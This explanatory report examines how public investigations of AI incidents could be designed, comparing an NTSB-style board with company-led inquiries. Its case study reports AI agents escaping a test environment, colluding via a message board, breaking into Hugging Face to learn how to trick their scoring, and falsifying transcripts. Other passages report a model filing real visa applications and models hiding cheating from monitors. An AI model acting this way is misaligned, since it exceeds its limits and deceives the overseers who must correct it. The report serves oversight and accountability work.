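# Designing Credible Public Investigations of AI Incidents and Anomalous AI Behavior

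## What an investigation of an AI incident must establish

An investigation of an AI incident is an inquiry into how an AI system came to cause harm or break the limits its operator had set. It is public when people outside the company that runs the system can read and judge the findings. Aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting accidents and studying their causes, but AI has only the beginnings of one. The need for one became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that use websites, programs and other tools to carry out tasks on their own) took a number of actions that nobody had told them to take.

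In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but, when the copy failed to load, found the real form on a live government website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. But readers of the disclosure cannot check it, and anyone who wants to know why the model did this, or whether it did anything similar elsewhere, must rely on Anthropic, which ran the test, keeps the records and was preparing a stock market listing at the time.

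The people affected may not know that there is anything to ask about. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A forum proposal, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, argues that a laboratory has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong commercial and political reasons to settle early on a coherent story. The proposal, which its author labels early-stage, bases this argument on incentives. The concern applies even to an honest company, because a company that investigates itself chooses which explanations to test and when to stop testing.

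### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior caused harm or broke the limits its operator had set. Official bodies tend to use only one of these two criteria. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), focuses on broken limits. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) Under the guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent seriously breaches its operator's rules or safeguards without instructions to do so, even if the breach affects nobody outside. The visa applications fit the agencies'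 definition well but barely fit the OECD's.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules, and California's law falls somewhere in between. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. But a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The wording matters in practice because a developer in California must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

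The federal definition also means that investigators have to look into the cause of an event before anyone can classify it. If an outsider hid instructions in a web page that the agent read (prompt injection), the agencies regard the agent's actions as instructed and look elsewhere for the cause of any control incident. The same misbehavior can therefore fall inside or outside the category depending on its cause.

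A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and can expose the same weaknesses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI. They also note that there is no settled way to count incidents, so twenty visa applications might count as one incident or as twenty.

Anomalous behavior is AI behavior that has no accepted explanation when it is reported. The term implies nothing about how serious the event was. Further study may reveal an incident, a near miss, an ordinary software fault or a user's misunderstanding. A system is misaligned if it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action does not prove misalignment, and that researchers who investigated alarming behavior have largely found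 benign explanations.

Reports come from witnesses, who may be users, outside researchers, victims, employees or anyone else who saw what a system did. Automated monitors catch many incidents, but humans reported 38.3% of those in generative AI cloud services, according to a count by Yan and colleagues cited by Sidhu and colleagues. The count covered production incidents at cloud providers, so it is only a rough guide to harms among the public, which monitors probably detect less often. Someone then has to triage the reports, sorting them into those to close, those to keep on file and those to investigate in full.

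### Four separate jobs

Receiving reports of AI incidents, finding their causes, assigning blame and enforcing rules require different evidence and, quite possibly, different institutions, though public debate often treats them as one task.

Whoever receives reports needs to hear about events early, before anyone can explain them. Regulators disagree about how much a first report should contain. On the European Commission's form, the reporter describes what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite root cause to a final report. Under the OECD's framework, the reporter would give much more causal detail at the outset. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for, since a report can supply the material for a causal analysis or merely flag an event that deserves one.

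Finding causes takes longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain. Choices in design and training predispose a system to fail, the circumstances of a task (its wording, the tools, the web pages the agent reads) trigger the failure, and the agent then makes an error of understanding or decision. A complete explanation of the visa case would have to cover the practice page that did not load, the agent's search for a substitute, the network access that let a test reach a live government site, and why filings in May did not prevent more in August. Some of these questions are about management. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, calls aviation the gold standard of investigation because its analysts almost always study the organizational decisions behind a technical failure, such as maintenance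 schedules and training.

Blame depends on who knew what and when, and whether they failed in a duty. Assigning it fairly requires a standard of proof and a chance for the accused to respond. Enforcement means fines, or orders to change a system or shut it down. *The first 72 hours* would keep such decisions separate from the technical investigation. Experts would establish what happened and how sure they are, and accountable officials, who must also weigh economic costs and civil liberties, would decide whether to halt access to a model.

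The main reason to separate causes from blame is that it encourages candor. As Hoefer points out, a frank report may set out exactly which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Engineers elsewhere could use these details to prevent the next incident, but a company that expects a plaintiff or prosecutor to use them to win a case has reason to write less. Separation has drawbacks, though. Someone injured by an AI system wants redress as well as an explanation, and a regulator who cannot use the findings must investigate again.

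It is also not yet clear how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed this question and the collection of evidence as matters for further work.

### How an AI incident differs from an air crash

Public investigators of an air crash can take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, but most of the equivalent evidence from an AI incident sits on the developer's computers. Ezell and colleagues say that an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because they draw on public information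 and voluntary submissions.

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described what a thorough outside investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behavior, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. They would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner. Nearly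 all of these steps require either the developer's consent or the legal power to compel cooperation.

Access to a developer's records and staff does not guarantee that an investigation will find the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with this access, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to produce the effect.

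Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the behavior. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents' "nondeterministic nature", meaning that the same model can respond differently to the same situation, so a single rerun in which the behavior does not recur does not refute a witness. The records can also mislead, because a model's chain of thought does not always reflect what drove its behavior. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. Agents can also tamper with the evidence, as some did in July 2026 when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified passages in some of the transcripts.

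Investigators of AI have a large advantage because they can rerun an incident with a single condition changed. *Model Incrimination* tests whether malign intent lies behind alarming behavior in this way. The researchers built six environments in which models behave in worrying ways, read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then altered the environment to see whether the behavior changed as each hypothesis predicted. Investigators could rerun the visa case with a practice form that loads, or with an explicit order to stay off live sites. The researchers have no independent way of knowing why a model acted, so they rely on several experiments that agree. Their practice cases are also tidier than a live incident inside a company.

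### Trustworthy and trusted

An investigation can deserve belief without getting it, because most people can never repeat the work. A trustworthy investigation is one whose methods deserve belief because the investigators saw the evidence that matters, tested rival explanations and reported what they could not settle. An investigation is credible to the extent that it is trusted, meaning that people who took no part in it accept its findings, including people who distrust the authorities.

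A careful inquiry held in private may reach the right answer but persuade nobody, so rumors continue and the next witness may see little point in coming forward. A superficial report with a famous name attached is arguably worse, because it may persuade nearly everyone while leaving the fault in place.

METR's findings appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One commenter objected that the investigators had lacked access to the model behind most of the activity and had relied on AI to read the transcripts. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but answered that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more. These comments show that attentive readers looked at the terms on which the investigators had worked, though a few comments on a specialist forum cannot show what the wider public thinks.

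An investigation should use sound methods and make the quality of its work visible, because outsiders otherwise have no basis for trusting it. If it pursues trust alone, it will drift toward public relations. *The first 72 hours* recommends a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, ranks the competing explanations, gives a level of confidence for each conclusion and preserves disagreement among the investigators. Skeptics can check at least part of such a report without trusting the people who wrote it.

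### The five parts of independence

An investigation is independent when it is free from those whose conduct it examines. Independence has five parts, and the organization being examined can grant some and withhold others.

Appointment covers who picks the investigators and who can drop them, including by not inviting them back. Money includes fees, in-kind help and the prospect of future work. Scope is the choice of questions, dates and models. Investigators restricted to one week in July cannot discover that the problem began in training in March. Access to evidence means access to logs, models and staff, with enough time to use them, and it matters a good deal who selects the sample. Publication is the power to decide what is published, when, and with which passages removed. A company can have good reasons to cut a passage, such as an unpatched security hole, but readers cannot tell whether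 a cut was necessary or just convenient for the company.

METR's inquiry was independent of OpenAI in some respects but not others. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the scope, could redact non-public information, and allowed the investigators on its premises for a total of six days. Calling an inquiry "independent" is therefore too imprecise to be of much use. Company control over one part of an inquiry can undermine independence in the rest. For example, an investigator with private funding and a free choice of questions is still limited if the company chooses which transcripts to provide.

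### The comparison with UFO inquiries

AI incidents have little history of public investigation, but unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), formerly called UFOs, have a long and troubled one. The US government has examined UAP reports since the 1940s, first through a series of Air Force projects and since 2022 through the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO). AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) reviewed all the official inquiries since 1945 and found no evidence that any of them had confirmed extraterrestrial technology. It also found that the vast majority of cases lacked usable data, that staffing had been irregular, and that belief in a cover-up had persisted regardless. Secrecy added to the confusion, because in many cases the people AARO interviewed named real classified programs and wrongly connected them with aliens. AI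 incidents resemble UAP cases in that they involve ambiguous reports, evidence that outsiders cannot see, and an official investigator who belongs to the organization under suspicion. The evidence itself is different, because AI systems leave logs, were built by a known company, and can be tested again, whereas nobody can repeat a sighting from 1952. UAP inquiries are therefore a better guide to how people come to believe or reject findings than to how investigators should reach them. They also offer a useful rule for unresolved cases, which is that a case the available evidence cannot explain is not evidence for any particular extraordinary explanation, such as an alien spacecraft or a scheming AI.

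### Who should investigate

Some people want a standing public investigation board that finds the causes of AI accidents and recommends changes but does not punish. Others would leave the company in charge and have it invite outside researchers, because they think only the company understands its systems well enough to move quickly. A third option is confidential reporting to government, and the White House has already put an official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents. Still others would publish the underlying evidence so that anyone can examine it.

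These camps differ over how much it matters who houses and pays the investigator, and over what officials should do when an explanation changes or two agencies contradict each other. They disagree about whether people are more likely to believe an investigation that publishes more. They also disagree about which witness reports deserve a full inquiry and how to treat insiders, the witnesses who work or have worked for the organization under investigation. Insiders often know the most and risk the most by speaking.

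## The case for an independent investigation board

Supporters of a standing investigation board argue that whoever explains an AI incident should have no stake in the explanation and should have a legal right to the evidence. The idea predates the incidents of 2026. In 2024, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that a safety board could find the root causes of significant AI incidents and share the lessons with developers, lawmakers and the public. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more serious accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines.

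### Why the NTSB stands alone

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress removed it from the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent from any other" (quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*). The department regulates and operates much of the transportation system, so an accident may well expose one of its own failures.

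A recent accident shows why an investigation board should be independent. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 flying from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the panel were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It traced the accident to Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, but it also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to make Boeing correct a recurring problem. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, as the board once was. If the board were still there, its investigators would have had to criticize colleagues in their own department.

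An AI regulator could face the same conflict. Officials who had tested a model before its release, or accepted its developer's safety plan, would have a reason to play down their part in a later incident. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that aviation keeps operators, regulators and investigators separate because companies otherwise tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them. This is a plausible inference from how aviation is organized, but it is not based on a comparison of countries with and without separate investigators.

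The NTSB's board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal 2024, and it runs on about $145 million a year. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases annually and assists with about 450 foreign ones. Most of these cases are small, and of the 1,436 reports the agency adopted in 2025, the board members voted on only 18. Staff issued the rest under delegated authority.

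### From notification to recommendations

An investigation starts with a duty to report. Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain other events, such as a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if no one was hurt. The operator does not have to explain anything yet, but it must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the board takes charge of them.

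Investigators are on call at all hours, and a team travels to the site of a major accident. They have legal powers to enter premises, inspect and test equipment, copy records and subpoena witnesses. The board's laboratory extracts data from recorders and other electronic devices, which it did 529 times in 2025. But the board cannot recover evidence that nobody kept. In the Alaska Airlines case, later sound had overwritten the cockpit recording of the accident, and factory workers had opened the panel without making the required record of its removal.

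The NTSB cannot employ a specialist in every engine and airframe, so it draws on outside experts. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organizations whose products, staff or operations were involved in the accident to send technical experts. The organizations are typically the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, and the FAA takes part by right. The experts join working groups on subjects such as engines, structures or crew performance, each led by an NTSB employee. Parties may not send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people claiming damages, and they may not release what they learn without the board's permission. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after a company executive discussed the Alaska Airlines case with reporters.

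The system gives the board both expertise and participants who favor different explanations. An airline has reason to notice a design flaw, while a manufacturer has reason to notice bad maintenance. The manufacturer also learns of a defect in its product early enough to fix it before the final report.

The board usually publishes a short preliminary report about a month after the accident. Each working group then writes a factual report, which the board publishes in a docket with much of the evidence. In complicated cases, the board also questions witnesses in public. In the summer of 2025, it held three days of hearings on that January's collision of an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The parties may check the facts and submit their own view of the cause, but the board's staff draft the analysis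 without them. In major cases, the board's members debate and vote on the analysis at a public meeting.

The board's investigation ends with a statement of probable cause, which is its judgment of what best explains the accident, along with any contributing factors and recommendations to named companies and agencies. The board can issue urgent recommendations much sooner. Within six weeks of the Washington collision, it had established that helicopters on one route could pass too close to planes using one of the runways, and it called for immediate changes. The transportation secretary acted on them at once, while the full investigation took a year. METR has suggested a similar sequence for AI incidents, with a quick, narrow inquiry followed by a longer search for causes.

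### Causes without blame

Aviation law separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, a statute bars using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board's regulations apply this bar only to its analysis and finding of probable cause, so litigants can still use the factual reports. Board employees may testify about the facts they found but may not offer opinions on the cause.

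Leaving blame aside also helps the analysis. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a paper on applying these methods to robots, describes learning as the core purpose of investigating accidents. It cites the widely used "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defense line up. An investigator looking for a culprit tends to stop at the last layer, where somebody made an obvious mistake.

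The NTSB has already investigated a death involving an AI system in this way. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had weak procedures for assessing risk and supervising its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. An engineer planning the next road test would learn far more from the board's report than from the criminal case, which settled only the driver's responsibility.

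A safe harbor is a legal promise that authorities will not use a candid report to penalize the person or company that made it. Unlike the bar on NTSB reports, which covers investigators' conclusions, it protects what a witness or company tells investigators. Confidential reporting programs in aviation rely on such promises. But if reporting an incident shielded all of it from the courts, the companies with the most to hide would benefit most. A workable safe harbor would therefore protect only the report itself, leave the underlying logs open to other investigators, and exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

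Chatzipanagiotis argues, in Ansari's summary, that the EU could substantially improve AI incident reporting under the AI Act, its main AI law, by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. The Act, whose duties take effect in stages, currently does neither. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to authorities that also enforce the law, and then investigates the incident itself. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in most cases, ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. This resembles the duty to preserve wreckage but is weaker, because the company does not need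 permission.

### Carrying the model over to AI

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, sets out what an AI version would need. It begins with the break-in at Hugging Face. California officials said the episode did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules did not require an outside investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI makes seven recommendations, each with a rough counterpart in aviation.

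| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Operators must report certain serious incidents even if they cause no injuries |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The NTSB investigates accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | The NTSB itself |
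| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Registration numbers on aircraft |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Flight recorders, and the duty to preserve wreckage and records |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Confidential reporting programs |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Published recommendations, which the NTSB tracks but cannot enforce |

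A government could follow the recommendation for independent investigations by creating a board or by approving private investigators. The other recommendations would be useful either way.

Before a board can request a developer's logs, someone has to work out whose agent was involved. This attribution is rarely difficult when an aircraft crashes, but it was a serious problem at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that the intruders carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehavior to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

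METR's proposal of July 2026 is mostly about what investigators should do once they have access. Companies would log incidents systematically and subject the most serious to a deeper inquiry, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. Not every incident could get such an inquiry, since a METR report that May had documented 44 across the major developers. Besides reading transcripts and rerunning the models, METR would like investigators to run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Few organizations other than the developer have the computing power for this, so a law creating a board would need to say whether the board could order a developer to run such tests under supervision. The NTSB's powers to inspect and test what already exists would not be enough, because ablation requires training another version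 of the model.

### Which records to keep

Investigators can use these powers only if developers have kept the right records. In their framework for incidents involving AI agents, Ezell and colleagues match each possible cause to the information needed to test it. They recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents retain that information for investigators.

Some incidents stem from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator who had the transcripts but no history of the prompt might have spent weeks looking for the cause in the training data.

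Other causes lie in the scaffolding, the software that passes information between a model, its user and its tools. Suppose an agent fails to correct a bug because the scaffolding left out some of the error messages. Its recorded reasoning will look careless unless the investigator can see what the model received. Similarly, a customer service agent might give poor advice only when a limit on tool requests keeps it from looking up orders, and a record of the conversation alone would not reveal this. A useful archive would therefore need to include the versions of the model, prompt and scaffolding in use at the time, along with each tool's permissions and responses.

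As *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned. But the Act does not define a way to prove which version of a model was running. Without such proof, a company could give investigators a complete log but a slightly different model, perhaps by accident, and they would test the wrong system.

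Keeping complete agent logs would create a privacy problem, because they can contain users' messages and browsing histories. The NTSB has a similar problem with cockpit recordings. Its investigators can listen to them, but by law the board cannot release the audio and may publish only the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could likewise read complete logs but publish only extracts.

### Victims and prosecutors need the same facts

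The protections that encourage candor can look unfair to someone injured by an AI system, since the company holds nearly all the evidence. If the company tells a board what went wrong and the law keeps that account out of court, the victim may know why the injury happened and still be unable to prove it. Prosecutors could face the same problem.

Aviation rules shield less of an investigation from outside use than people often suppose. In the United States, families can sue, obtain company documents through the courts, and use the NTSB's factual reports in their lawsuits, but not its finding of probable cause. European rules on air accidents let the competent authority release protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. If the US attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused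 an accident, the FBI takes priority over the board.

These rules would be harder to apply to AI. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, looked at first like an ordinary crime. If every apparent hacking case went to the police first, an AI board would get some of its most important cases late, perhaps after the evidence had become part of a prosecution. The law would have to let the police and the board start investigating at the same time, with copies of the same preserved logs.

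The line between fact and analysis is also less clear in AI incidents. A report on a mechanical failure can state as fact that a bolt was missing, and leave the conclusion that poor training was the reason to its analysis. But a report on an AI incident might list among its facts that a model knew it had left its test environment, even though this is an interpretation of the model's written reasoning. A court could easily give that statement too much weight.

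The objection is a good argument for narrow protections. Logs and other records that existed before the investigation should remain available to victims and prosecutors, and a company should still face penalties for failing to report. The protections should cover material that an investigation would not otherwise obtain, such as an engineer's frank account of a decision. Even these narrow protections have a drawback, because that account will sometimes be the best evidence of negligence.

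### Boards cannot compel change

The NTSB has no power to regulate or penalize anyone. It reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is a high rate for advice that most recipients are free to ignore, though the board itself decides what counts as compliance, and the figure excludes open recommendations. Results also vary; in 2025 the aviation office closed 17 recommendations with an acceptable response and 8 without one. These figures don't measure how many of the changes companies would have made anyway.

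The aftermath of the Washington collision shows how slow reform can be when a recommendation needs a new law. The board made its main recommendations in January 2026. The next month its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the requirements in a House bill "watered-down" and said it was misleading for House members to claim that the bill addressed the recommendations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (2026). By late July the House and Senate still had competing measures. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, described a months-long standoff, and Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reported that the agency was asking lawmakers to reconcile the two. On December 7, more than 22 months after the crash, lawmakers announced a bill that would equip all military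 and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace with systems that help pilots locate other planes, and Congress was ready to vote, according to AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

The board's findings shaped the dispute, though one can read the episode as a failure of the independent-board model. Because the board had published what it thought was necessary, Homendy could say exactly where the House bill fell short, and the families of the dead and members of Congress had a standard for judging the alternatives. A board that could impose its own recommendations would in effect be a regulator, and it would have past decisions to defend when the next accident came.

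The weakness would be worse in AI. When the NTSB asked for urgent changes around the airport, the transportation secretary already had the authority to make them. An AI board might find no official with comparable authority over a developer's training methods, and its recommendations would go mainly to the developers themselves. GovAI's proposal for mandatory repair plans, with follow-up, is therefore important to the whole scheme. Legislators could also adopt a milder requirement. US law obliges the transportation secretary to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, and a similar duty on AI developers would at least make any refusal public.

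### Dependence on the companies and the shortage of skills

The party system gives the NTSB expertise it could not afford, but it also makes the agency rely on companies that may later be defendants. A manufacturer's engineer can steer a working group away from an awkward question without lying, because the group relies on that engineer to know which tests are worth running. Companies can also be slow to provide information. Two months after the Alaska Airlines accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of all the workers on its door team. Boeing supplied the full list after the hearing.

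In aviation, rivalry among the parties limits the danger, but in many AI incidents only one party would have relevant knowledge. If a developer's agent misbehaves inside the developer's own test environment, there is no counterpart to an airline or union that could dispute the developer's account. The Hugging Face case was unusual because the company under attack had its own logs and the skill to analyze them. A board could bring in experts from competing laboratories, who would understand the technology, but developers would resist showing them trade secrets, and the competitors might be eager to find fault.

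A board would need people who can test and train advanced models themselves, so that it doesn't depend on the developer. AI companies pay such people far more than the federal government normally can. Nonprofits that do similar work, such as METR, are small and often need the companies' cooperation. The NTSB already faces some of this problem in transportation. In its budget request, it lists AI and advanced automation among the technologies that have made investigations harder, and it requests money to train staff to deal with them.

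The shortage is a reason to start small. The NTSB investigates thousands of accidents, but its members vote on fewer than twenty reports a year. An AI board could also be useful with only a few full investigations. It would need permanent experts who could recognize a misleading answer, and it could hire others for particular cases. It would also need its own computing budget so that it wouldn't have to negotiate each experiment with the company under investigation.

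### Bills before Congress

At least one bipartisan bill in Congress would create a board that covers AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, published in November during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use.

In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to study major computer security failures. Unlike the NTSB, it could not subpoena evidence, and its members were officials and industry experts who held other jobs. It published several reports before the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The value of a cyber and AI board would depend heavily on whether Congress gave it full-time investigators and the power to demand logs and access to models.

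Other proposals deal mainly with reporting and auditing. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, is meant to improve the tracking and processing of AI incidents. Under a House bill that Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office announced in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers of the most advanced models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act combines incident reports with independent audits and an emergency authority. A draft framework from June would make large developers hire independent organizations to confirm that they are following their own safety plans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).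 These measures could give a board its first warnings and some of its evidence, but they would not replace a board, because an audit can confirm that a company followed its safety plan without explaining why a model still escaped.

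## The case for company-led investigation with invited outsiders

None of these bills has become law, so an American AI developer can still decide whether to let outsiders investigate an incident. There is a serious argument for leaving that decision to the developer. It built the system, its engineers know how to read the logs, and it can start work the day it notices a problem. It can then invite outside researchers to check its conclusions. Because it chooses them and signs an agreement with them, it may show them material that its lawyers would fight to keep from a government agency.

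Legal powers do not guarantee speed. The NTSB, for example, had to wait for Boeing's list of factory workers. A willing developer can hand over new records within days. It also has a reason to find the cause, since it cannot safely resume testing until it knows what went wrong. It is less clear whether companies share more with invited outsiders than with investigators who can compel disclosure, because governments have hardly begun to demand this kind of evidence.

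Outside researchers have worked with AI companies for years, usually on narrow tasks and under tight control. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain one of its freely downloadable models to do dangerous things, but METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The terms had loosened somewhat by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Both reviews assessed risk in general, and the fullest trial of invited outsiders after an actual incident came in summer 2026.

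### Six days at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and announced this the next day. On July 29 it agreed on terms for an outside investigation, and the investigators arrived that evening. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their report on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which is only slightly longer than the NTSB takes to produce a preliminary report on an air crash.

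The agreement set seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the hacking exercises themselves contribute to the misbehavior?

OpenAI asked for the question about the exercises. The others closely followed questions that METR had proposed for such investigations earlier that month.

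To answer these questions, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also used free computing credits from OpenAI, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate, mostly to have AI models read the transcripts.

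OpenAI originally planned for two days. In their first draft, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two more. They pointed out gaps in the data in their second draft, and OpenAI did the same again. The extra visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple rule meant to catch every agent that had used the main message board that week. With the smaller set, they had mistaken a recurring word in the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually an agent's name, usually that of a leading organizer.

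The investigators could also test whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimate from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators who must rely on a company for records could use the same check, although it would miss misconduct that left no message.

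All this supports the case for company-led investigation. OpenAI also removed safety filters that had blocked the analysis of hacking material, and it raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. A court could not easily have ordered such help, and certainly not within days. But the investigators needed OpenAI's goodwill at every step. If the company had stopped helping after the first visit, they would have published a much poorer report, and few readers could have told what was missing.

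The outsiders also explained that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it. Many press accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators' explanation that the agents could already produce those answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

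### What the terms left out

Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training or how to correct it. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Two other subjects were also excluded: similar misbehavior during training, which dated back to May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review.

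METR had wanted far more. In July it proposed searching training data, which, according to The Decoder, could have shown how often similar incidents had occurred there. The August investigation documented in detail what the agents did and said in one week, but it could not explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents willing to act that way.

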